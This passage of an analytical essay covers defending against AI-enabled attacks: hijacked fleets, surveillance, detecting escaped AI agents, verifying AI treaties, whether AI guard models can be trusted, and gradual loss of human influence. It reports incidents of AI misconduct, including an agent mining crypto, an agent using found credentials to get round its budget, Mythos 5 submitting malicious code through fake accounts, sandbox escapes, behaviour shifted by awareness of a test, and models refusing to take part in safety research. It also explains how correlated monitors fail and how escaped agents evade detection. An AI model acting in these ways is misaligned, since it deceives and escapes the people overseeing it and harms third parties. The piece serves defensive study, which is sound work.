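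Most of these machines would be of little use in combat. The world has more than 4 million industrial robots, but most are fixed in place. Humanoid robots typically run for only a few hours between charges. Cars are the most worrying because there are so many of them and a single vehicle can kill many people, as when a truck driver killed 86 in Nice in 2016. Hijacked machines could do terrible damage within hours, but to hold power afterward, an AI would still need people to repair and recharge them.

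Interceptor drones are of little use against a city's own cars. Other protections would matter more.

**Secure updates.** A modern car installs only software that carries the maker's digital signature, so anyone who controls the signing key controls every car from that maker. To protect the key, makers can split it among several people and keep it offline. They can also send each update to a few cars first, because withdrawing a bad update quickly may not be enough. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If a maker of a million cars updates 1 percent of them and waits a day, a bad update noticed in that time reaches only 10,000 cars. A patient attacker could get around this with code that does nothing until every car has it.

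**Physical cut-offs.** An emergency switch that breaks the power circuit to a robot's motors works whatever the software does, but someone has to reach it. A separate radio receiver that can only stop the machine lets an operator do so from a distance. An intruder who took control of this channel could at most halt the fleet, though that would still be serious for ambulances.

**Limits on remote control.** A warehouse robot can send reports to its maker without accepting movement commands from outside the building. Waymo says its remote staff advise its driverless taxis but do not steer them. This kind of limit protects people only if the machine's own hardware enforces it, since an intruder could otherwise change it.

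A drone factory can keep its machines off the internet, require a person to approve any design change, and store explosives elsewhere. A hijacked delivery drone without a warhead is much less dangerous than an attack drone, so guarding explosives helps against terrorists as well.

### Who can afford protection

Interceptors and walls work the same way no matter who launched the drone, but attackers differ in how many drones they have and how much warning they give. A terrorist may launch ten drones without warning, while Russia has thousands but Ukraine watches for them every night. A rogue AI that hijacked a large fleet could attack with many drones and no warning, and it might also attack the computers that connect the defenders' sensors to their weapons. Ukraine's defense ministry has discussed joining different missile systems into a single network, which should use scarce missiles better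 but would be a more valuable target for an intruder.

Most governments can afford interceptors but not the crews to operate them. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, so guarding 1,000 substations would take 10,000. Automated guns could reduce that number. In Ukraine, where companies are allowed to run their own air defenses, private units have destroyed more than 60 targets with automated turrets. But if a turret near an airport chooses its own targets, a mistake could do more harm than the attack. Poorer countries would do better to start with walls, nets and spare transformers.

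### Signs that defense is gaining

The number of drones that get through each month is a better measure than the interception rate, which can be misleading. Analysts can check this number against satellite images, power cuts and hospital records, which neither army fully controls.

The time defenders take to recover from each new type of drone may be even more informative. Russia began launching jet-powered drones in large numbers in July, and five months later Ukraine still stopped a smaller share of them than it had of all drones in March. If defenders need only two months to stop 90 percent of the next type, they are learning faster than attackers. If another type appears before they have recovered from the last one, they are falling behind, even in months when they stop a larger share of drones.

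Peaceful countries could run their own tests. A police team might launch harmless drones from a van near a power station, without warning the guards, and count how many reach the transformers. Regulators could hire hackers to try to send a false update to a test fleet of cars or robots, then record how many machines act on it and how many seconds it takes to stop them all.

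## Using AI to watch for dangerous activity and to verify agreements

A drone launched from a nearby truck leaves guards only a few minutes to respond, but Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing its attack on Russian airfields. Russian police could have stopped it at any point in that time if they had known where to look. AI makes this kind of watching easier, because software can go through more video, payment records and network logs than any police force. Governments could use it to find people preparing an attack and AI agents running without authorization, and to check that other states are keeping an agreement on AI.

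### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that if a future weapon were so easy to make that anyone could destroy a city, states might have to watch everyone closely enough to stop the few who would try. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output. He thinks the savings from reduced crime could plausibly exceed the cost.

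He counts the danger of such weapons as one reason for states to build the system, but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger. The system would have to be ready before such a weapon appeared, because instructions for making one might spread within hours and the system would take years to build. He admits that having it ready would be "turnkey totalitarianism." To lower that risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system could run, and showing officials only the information they need.

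The main objection is that a ruler who controlled the tags could stop a rebellion as easily as a terrorist attack, and would probably take over the independent bodies first. AI also removes an older limit on tyranny, which was that surveillance required many people. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 employees, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people, and any of them could refuse an order or talk. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could help despots. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which criticizes his argument, accepts that he offers only a reason in favor of surveillance and not a final verdict, so the two disagree mainly about which danger is greater.

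Watching citizens would also do little to prevent war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that used strong control over their own people to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a government applies a detector to a billion people, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent. That is a million innocent people. If one person in a million is preparing an attack, there are 1,000 attackers, and a detector that catches 99 percent of them flags 990. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is then

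990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

Bostrom mentions that frightened states might imprison anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting mass murder. A person flagged by this detector would still fall below that threshold. If the detector ran every day and its errors were random, it would flag each innocent person about once every three years.

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 1,000 innocent people and 980 attackers flagged, if the two tests made their mistakes independently. But their mistakes would often be related. For example, a novelist researching terrorism might set off both tests for the same reason.

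Watching a place that attackers have to pass through works better. If all 1,000 attackers must buy something from suppliers who have a million customers, the same detector raises about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 990 correct ones, and nobody has to watch the other 999 million people. DNA-order screening uses this approach. Bostrom himself would start with partial measures of this sort, such as tracking important materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. These measures fail if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, which is the case he designed the tags for.

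### AI agents that run without authorization

An AI agent that keeps itself running outside human control needs a computer, a network connection, and either money or stolen resources. Any of these can reveal it. In 2026 a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team's firewall raised alerts, which the researchers first took for a wrong setting or an outside break-in. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that they found the cause by matching the times of the alerts to the times when the agent was running code.

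An AI monitor can make that comparison in real time. *RSIGym* (2026) describes experiments in which a monitoring agent read everything a research agent did and spent. When the research agent, Anthropic's Opus 5, found login credentials and used them to get around its budget, the monitor reported it and the researchers stopped the run. By then, the agent had made 15 unauthorized requests, worth six cents.

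The monitor could catch six cents of misuse because it saw every log. Outsiders see far less. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about what they could look for:

- **Payments.** A very active agent would use about $75 of computing a day, or $27,000 a year. It might pay in cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank. But many businesses have automated bills of that size.
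- **Rented computing power.** A cloud company might notice an account that buys servers and never seems to have a person behind it. An agent that has broken into someone else's account looks like an ordinary customer.
- **Network traffic.** If the agent's model runs on an AI company's servers, the agent has to contact them at each step of its reasoning. One cybersecurity director called monitoring this traffic the most reliable method available today. So many programs now use these services, though, that only unusual amounts or times stand out.

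An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model does not contact any AI company. The same director said that systems as capable as the leading ones need at least 8 to 16 AI chips. The world has about 20 million, so the agent could run on less than a millionth of them, and if it used them without permission, there would be no new bill to find. An agent on a home computer would be even harder to notice, but some of the experts thought models that small reason too poorly to be much of a threat.

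AI may not be able to detect escaped AI agents by looking for unusual behavior. Security teams have tried for years to make software do this, and one engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that." Lists of known attack patterns worked better, but nobody has such a list for escaped AI agents because there are no confirmed cases to learn from. The earlier calculation about false alarms among innocent people also applies to the billions of harmless programs that a detector would have to check.

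The best place to catch an agent is therefore inside the company that runs it, before it escapes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent is copying itself elsewhere, there is "no single off switch." Even if the copies were found, a diplomatic problem would remain. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players advising the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents needed above all to establish who or what was behind it.

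### How inspectors would check an AI treaty

States are easier to watch than single agents in one respect, because training a leading model takes a lot of equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Suppose the United States and China agree not to deploy a new model widely until it has passed a safety test. Inspectors would have to confirm that each side describes its declared work truthfully, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

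Verification would begin with counting chips. Each country would declare what chips it has and where they are, and inspectors would compare these declarations with factory records. New chips are fairly easy to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. Older chips are harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.1 million more to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone could fit 1 percent of those 3.4 million chips into four data centers that each use less than that.

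Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as AI training becomes more efficient. If a forbidden project needs 40,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, in two years the project would need only 10,000, which would fit in a single building that satellites might miss.

At the declared sites, inspectors would measure how hard the chips are working. A data center with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If power meters indicate that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared jobs account for only 240,000 chip-days, the owner has to explain the other 60,000, which is as much as 2,000 chips could do in that month. Inspectors might also be able to tell from the meters what kind of work the chips are doing, since training a model and answering users' questions draw power in different patterns. *Verifying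 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea with measurements from a real Nvidia H200.

Meters cannot show whether a job was the one its owner declared, so inspectors would replay part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved version, which would expose any later change. The inspectors then pick stretches of training at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check that each one ends at the next saved version. Replaying 60 stretches has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing at least one false stretch if 5 percent are false, but only about a 6 percent chance if one in a thousand is. Rounding differences can also make an accurate rerun end with slightly different parameters, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

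Secure hardware could make much of this automatic. A chip could keep a signed log of the programs it runs, but China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's chips have no back door. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine openly published designs and compare them with scans of finished chips. For chips already in use, separate devices could record the data passing between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center, so that the owner could later be asked to show which declared job produced it.

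Inspectors can also interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. If 200 engineers know about a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent. AI could weaken this safeguard by doing the engineers' work, so that fewer people know about the project. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 10 percent.

### Which methods are ready

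The ratings below draw mainly on Baker and colleagues and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now, with nuclear inspections as a model | Enough staff to watch continuously |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Evidence of how often they expose a determined state |
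| Chip inventories | Few manufacturers to monitor, most owners known | The location of many older chips |
| Power meters | Laboratory measurements | Tamper-proof equipment, tests at full scale against cheating |
| Network recorders | Designs | Devices that both sides have examined and trust |
| Replaying declared work | Basic methods | Ways to catch code and data written to fool the replay |
| Secure chips | Some security features already common | Designs that rivals trust, adopted by the main chipmakers |

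Inspectors and whistleblower programs could therefore start soon. The other methods will probably take years. Secure chips will probably take the longest, because manufacturers have to design and produce them and owners have to replace their old chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest overview, is by researchers from both countries and also concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

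Until the better methods are ready, a state that distrusts the monitoring could demand that its rival switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, since the owners would lose all the income they could get from the chips.

None of this would verify the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. A drone that picks its own targets may need only one small chip, so inspectors who count data centers would not see it.

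### Checking without seeing secrets

Neither country will let its rival's inspectors copy its best model. One solution is a small group of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. The developer loads the model, code and data onto these computers, which rerun the chosen part of the computation and report only a pass or fail.

AI could make such a sealed room much more useful. A human inspector could never read all the training data, and would remember some of what they did read. An AI model inside the room could read everything, answer questions that both governments had agreed on, such as whether the data includes experiments on dangerous viruses, and then be erased. A thousand yes-or-no answers reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while the parameters of a leading model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. But both governments would have to trust the same AI inspector,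 and a developer might hide text in the code to manipulate the inspector.

### A demonstration that would make a treaty checkable

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for *red teaming*, in which experts try to defeat the system. The most convincing test would use a real data center that two rival governments equip together. One team would secretly train a forbidden model on some days, and inspectors would try to identify those days. If they caught 60 out of 60 independent attempts, the governments could be fairly confident that the system misses fewer than 5 percent of similar attempts.

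They should count false accusations just as carefully. If a treaty covered 1,000 data centers and the system checked each one daily with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, it would produce about one false accusation a day. That is far more manageable than a million false alarms, because inspectors could visit one site a day to check whether the alarm was real.

A second team would try to steal a planted file from the sealed computers, and a third would hide a few thousand chips somewhere in its own country for the other side to find. Inspectors would have many chances to find a project that runs for six months. If they had an independent 10 percent chance each week, they would find it 94 percent of the time. Those odds could deter a government that fears the consequences of being caught, but not one that expects to finish before it is caught.

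## Whether the AI that defends can be trusted

An AI inspector in a sealed room is useful only if both governments can trust its answers, and a hospital likewise has to trust an AI that guards its network. Any guard makes mistakes, but when the attacker is a rogue AI, the guard may also be a copy of it or a closely related model.

Suppose a power company uses a leading developer's model to guard its control systems, and the developer's newest model escapes. The two models were probably trained on much the same data and in similar ways. If that training gave the escaped model aims its developers did not intend, the guard model may have them too. Even if the guard model's aims are fine, the escaped model may be good at predicting what it will overlook. Police officers can also sympathize with criminals, but they differ from one another, so a whole police force is less likely to share that fault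 than many copies of one model are.

Defenders can hardly avoid using a model related to the one they are defending against, because only a few companies make the best models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. A criminal who got past Fable's safeguards would be attacking with the same model that many defenders use.

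### Five guards and one cause

Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same attack once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). Now add a 2 percent chance that a single cause disables all five together. The chance that they all miss becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.02,

or about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times as high.

Adding more monitors of the same kind barely helps. With ten of them, the chance that an attack gets past them all is still about 1 in 50, because the common cause of failure disables all ten. A safeguard that this cause doesn't affect helps much more, even if it is a poor one. If a person reads the logs and catches only half of the attacks that the monitors miss, the chance falls to about 1 in 100.

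Copies of the defending AI could all fail together because of a gap in the training data, a bad update from the developer, or a hidden instruction that works on every copy. A human attacker could exploit any of these. The copies might also share an aim that leads them to let a rogue AI through deliberately, though they would have no reason to do this for a terrorist.

Testing the five guard models separately would not reveal that they fail together, since each would seem to miss about one attack in ten. If joint failures occur at random, testing all five on the same 150 staged attacks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. But if they occur because the models behave differently when an attack is real, no number of staged attacks will expose them.

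Using defensive AIs from different developers should make their failures less alike, but nobody knows by how much. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a comparison of models that search for software flaws. A security firm told Anthropic that all the other leading models it tested had missed the same one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If four other models had each missed 30 percent of those bugs independently, all four would have missed fewer than one in a hundred. This is weak evidence, because the firm is unnamed and the result depends on how many models it tested, but it suggests that models from different companies overlook some of the same things.

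### Mythos 5 attacks a real project

The best-documented misconduct by a defending model happened in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models can hack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

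AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Whoever planted the back door in XZ Utils spent about two years on a similar scheme. This time the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. Neither of the protections that worked, the maintainer's refusal and the network monitoring, relied on the model's good intentions.

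Mythos 5 was already in use for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offered it for this purpose through Project Glasswing, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI stresses that its test conditions differed from commercial use. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

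In October, AISI researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an investigation based on simulated replays. It found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. But a mistaken belief does not fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. According to AISI, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Anthropic, which did its own analysis, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

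The model seems to have attacked to complete its assigned task, so the attack is poor evidence that it has long-term plans of its own. It is better evidence of how the model would perform as a guard. An AI that mistakes a real person for a simulated one could also mistake a real break-in for an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. A company that buys guards from three developers may therefore have this weakness in all three.

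Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for more. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

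This suggests that such incidents are rare, but Claude was checking the work of other Claude models and would miss incidents that fall in a blind spot they share. Finding the four known cases is only a modest test, because a reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

### Better results, but from tests

Newer models have behaved much better. Anthropic built a deliberately weak *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and counted how often each model used outside credentials or files. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, according to Pogorelec, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

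A rate of 3.1 percent is still high for an AI defender that works around the clock. If 100 copies of Mythos 5.2 each faced one comparable temptation, the chance that at least one gave in would be about 96 percent. Ordinary defensive work probably presents fewer temptations than scenarios Anthropic designed to create them.

A larger problem is that the models often suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Because a model can consider this without acting differently, Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to see when awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. It found such a connection in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and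 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Without that estimate, the 3.1 percent figure is hard to interpret. If awareness of a test shaped the model's choices in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and the model always behaved well in those, its rate in the rest would be 3.1/0.57, or about 5 percent, still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. But if merely considering that it might be in a test was enough to keep the model well behaved, and it considered this in 96 percent of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 3.1/0.04, or about 78 percent. These calculations are only illustrative, because the percentages come from different tests.

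Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 attacked people it had decided were simulated. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

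After the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and an outside commentary, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which gives the reasoning behind the rating, judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects everything they do. If they did, the report considers Anthropic's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Such misalignment would disable every guard built on the model at once.

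An AI used for defense can also fail by refusing to work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research.

### Defenses nobody has to trust while using them

Passive defenses avoid most of these problems, because no AI makes decisions while they are in use. Suppose an AI designed the masks in a national stockpile and 1 percent of them are defective. Testing 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective mask. The results also apply to the untested masks, because a mask works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas an AI model might behave well only during tests.

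Proofs give software a similar advantage. Anthropic reports that before their release, its newest models took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who distrusts the models has to confirm that the formal version states this theorem and rests on accepted assumptions, and a small program can check the rest. If software is proved to meet its specification, people have to read only the specification.

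Other passive defenses, such as patches and vaccines, are harder to check than a filter or a proof. Testers can confirm that an AI-written patch stops the known attack, but they can't rule out that it adds a new flaw. A dishonest AI could also write code that works properly until a certain date. A vaccine trial measures the vaccine's effects, whatever the AI's reasons for choosing it, but can miss rare or slow harm. People therefore still need some trust in the AI that designed these defenses, or in whoever checked its work.

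| Defense | What AI does while it is in use | What people lose if the AI is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, air filters, walls | Nothing | Time, if a bad design fails its tests |
| Proved-correct code | Nothing | Protection from attacks the specification overlooks |
| AI-written patches | Nothing | Flaws stay open, and new ones may appear |
| Vaccines and drugs | Nothing | Time and money spent on candidates that fail trials |
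| DNA-order screening | May judge what a sequence does | Some dangerous orders get through |
| Early detection of outbreaks | May help interpret the sequencing data | Days of warning |
| Interceptor drones | Steers the last part of the chase | Drones get through, or a friendly aircraft is hit |
| Network guards | Watches traffic and may change settings | Everything the guard has permission to reach |
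| AI treaty inspectors | Reads secret data and answers agreed questions | Assurance that the rival is complying |

The damage an AI-operated defense could cause depends heavily on what the AI is allowed to do. An AI that guards a network and can only raise alarms may fail by missing attacks or raising too many alarms. One that can also change passwords and shut down machines could lock out its owners. Removing those powers makes the AI safer but slows the defense, because a person has to respond to each alarm, and that delay matters against an attacker that works in seconds.

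People can sometimes benefit from AI without leaving it in charge. For example, Shirudo's agent writes shields, but a person approves them. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also requires human review when companies use Mythos 5 to scan their code. Review works best when the AI produces a few things that people have time to examine, because a person can't review thousands of decisions an hour.

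### Does defense presuppose alignment?

Defense that works only when the defending AI is aligned can't serve as a backup in case alignment fails. LeCun's picture of good AI defeating bad AI and Barak's comparison of computing power both assume that the good AI exists. In the earlier example, attackers had 1 percent of the world's computing power and defenders used 5 percent. If the defenders' models sided with a rogue AI, it would have 6 percent and the defenders would have none. Adding more AI guards of the same kind would then increase the rogue AI's share.

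Masks, walls and code that has been proved correct do not depend on AI being aligned. In the five-guard calculation, a passive barrier acts as a sixth guard that the common cause cannot disable. A barrier that stops 90 percent of the attacks the monitors miss would lower the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. People could also build many of these barriers without AI, although it would take longer.

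But barriers cannot find a hidden data center or chase a drone, and masks only help if people know when to put them on. Barriers also don't remove the attacker. A rogue AI that failed to get into one power company could keep trying others until somebody found it and shut it down. Finding it among billions of harmless programs would probably require AI.

So defense relies partly on alignment, and how much depends on the attacker. Against a terrorist, the defending AI mainly has to be competent. It may make frequent errors, but they don't usually favor that terrorist, and adding different AI guards steadily reduces them. Against a rogue AI, the errors may all favor the attacker. Defenders should then rely on an AI guard only where they have good evidence that it is aligned, or where they could survive it siding with the attacker. Protection from an inhaled pathogen comes closest to meeting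 the second condition, because the masks would still work, while monitoring an AI treaty is much further from meeting it.

### Switching the defender off

Developers mostly publish failure rates for one model at a time. AISI could instead run 3,000 staged attacks past three AI guards from different companies and count how many attacks all three miss. If each guard misses 10 percent of attacks, and the misses are independent, all three should miss about three of the same attacks. If all three miss 60, a common cause probably makes them fail together on about 2 percent of the attacks, and adding a fourth guard of the same sort would help little.

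It is harder to learn how the guards behave when they do not suspect a test. AISI describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent," because they must establish whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the chance, not only whether it can. A company could plant harmless signs of a break-in among the real traffic that its AI guard watches, then compare the guard's miss rate there with its miss rate in the laboratory. Similar rates would make the laboratory results much more believable. Interpretability tools could help confirm that the guard had not recognized the planted signs as a test.

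Companies could also test how much their security depends on the AI being aligned. A power company, for example, could switch off its AI guards for a weekend while hired attackers tried to break in and reach a harmless copy of its control system. In a second exercise, the attackers would start with the guards' passwords and permissions, as if the AI had turned against the company. If the attackers failed both times, the company would not need an aligned AI to keep the power on. If they failed the first time but succeeded the second, the AI guards would be a serious weakness, and the company should reduce their permissions.

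## Whether defense can address a gradual loss of human influence

People could gradually lose influence to AI systems that never turn against anyone, even if every mask, patch and interceptor worked perfectly. This differs from a power company's AI guards turning against it, which hired attackers can simulate to test whether the company would survive.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Constitutions and good intentions matter too, but a ruler or company that treats people badly enough has usually lost something it depended on. The argument has five steps:

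1. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pay attention to them. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by withholding their work, money, obedience or attention.
2. AI becomes able to do most of what institutions need people for, at lower cost.
3. Competition rewards institutions that switch. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't.
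4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who have less to withhold.
5. Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.

In 2024, about 84 percent of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes, and only about 11 percent came from taxes on company profits. A government funded this way loses money when people are too sick or too poorly educated to work, but it would lose much less if it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits.

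Military service has also given people influence. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, an argument that young people could not make in a country defended by drones.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes most of the theory but accepts its point about culture. Until now, ideas have lasted only if the people who held them could stay alive and working. If a movement persuaded its followers to stop farming, they would starve, but once AI does the farming, such a movement could keep growing.

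The fifth step could speed up the whole process. People without jobs pay little tax, so the state depends on them less and has less reason to limit the use of AI at work. Suppose people's influence in each of the three areas starts at 100 points, and AI directly removes 2 points a year. With no feedback, 64 points remain after 18 years. If each area also loses an extra point a year for every 10 points the others have lost on average, only about 9 remain. (The numbers are illustrative.)

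### A loss without an attacker

A hypothetical city adopts AI over fifteen years. The hospital lets an AI choose treatments because more patients survive. The police send drones into dangerous buildings so that no officer gets shot. The council has an AI draft its budget, a job that used to take forty employees three months, and uses the savings to cut taxes. Each change is legal, and most residents welcome it. In the fifteenth year, residents want a different kind of budget. The council can reject the AI's draft, but nobody at city hall knows how to write another.

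*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, the council has lost control of its budget, although the AI hasn't gained control and may have no goals of its own. Chin and colleagues think AI far below superintelligence can cause this kind of loss.

Handing over work is not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. If the city could still hire and train forty budget officers, it could undo its mistake.

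### What defense preserves

Most defenses preserve the way things are. A lock keeps a burglar out, a smoke alarm warns of a fire, and insurance pays to restore the house. As the smoke alarm shows, a defense doesn't need an attacker, but it does need a normal condition to compare things with. Everyone agrees that a house should not be on fire, but people in the city would not agree on the point at which their council had handed over too much to AI.

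A network guard checks whether the person changing a setting has permission. Everyone who changed the city had permission, so the guard would not have stopped them. By the fifteenth year, it would be protecting the AI-run system from anyone who tried to change it without permission. Such protection is good only if the system it preserves is good. For example, the techniques that stop criminals from manipulating a bank's AI would also stop dissidents from manipulating a dictator's censorship software.

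Some people would leave the problem to future AI, which they expect to be clever enough to solve it. In a 2025 essay about "shell games and flinches," Jan Kulveit compares this kind of answer to a street trick in which the ball is always under another shell. For example, someone might say that the state will tax AI companies and share out the money. If asked why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do so, they might answer that AI advisers will keep politicians honest. But the politicians would choose the advisers, so the hard part would remain.

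### Information defense

*d/acc* lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and convincing people to trust it or distrust each other. Buterin's information defense addresses persuasion, so it applies mainly to the cultural part of the argument. It could help people notice that they are losing influence and agree on what is happening.

Community Notes has the best evidence. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that once a correction appeared on a post, people reposted it about 46 percent less than they otherwise would have. Because corrections usually came late, the reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12 percent. Blockworks reported Buterin's own reservation that users who dislike how Community Notes works cannot choose a different algorithm. The company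 that owns X therefore controls the tool.

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the odds show how likely bettors think each event is. Such a market could warn the public about the effects of a policy, but people with more money can influence the odds more. Before the 2024 US presidential election, one French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several accounts. If AI companies and their owners came to hold most of the world's money, they could have the most influence on the odds.

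The privacy tools include *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being a citizen over 18, without revealing anything else. These proofs could keep automated accounts out of a public consultation and let employees criticize their company anonymously.

All these tools improve what people know and what they can safely say, but they don't give people anything new to withhold as leverage, so a well-informed public could watch its influence decline without being able to stop it. The tools would help most while voters and workers still have power to use.

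### An AI advocate for each person

People also lose influence because they are slow and have little time. An AI working for one resident could read the city's entire budget overnight and object for her to the item that would close her library.

In February 2026 Buterin proposed a version of this for DAOs, online organizations whose members vote on decisions with digital tokens. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* explains that each member's personal AI agent would learn from their writing and stated values, vote on routine matters, and pass important or unclear ones back to them. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a response from a rival project, agrees that low turnout and large token holders are a problem, but argues that people should cast their own votes in secret.

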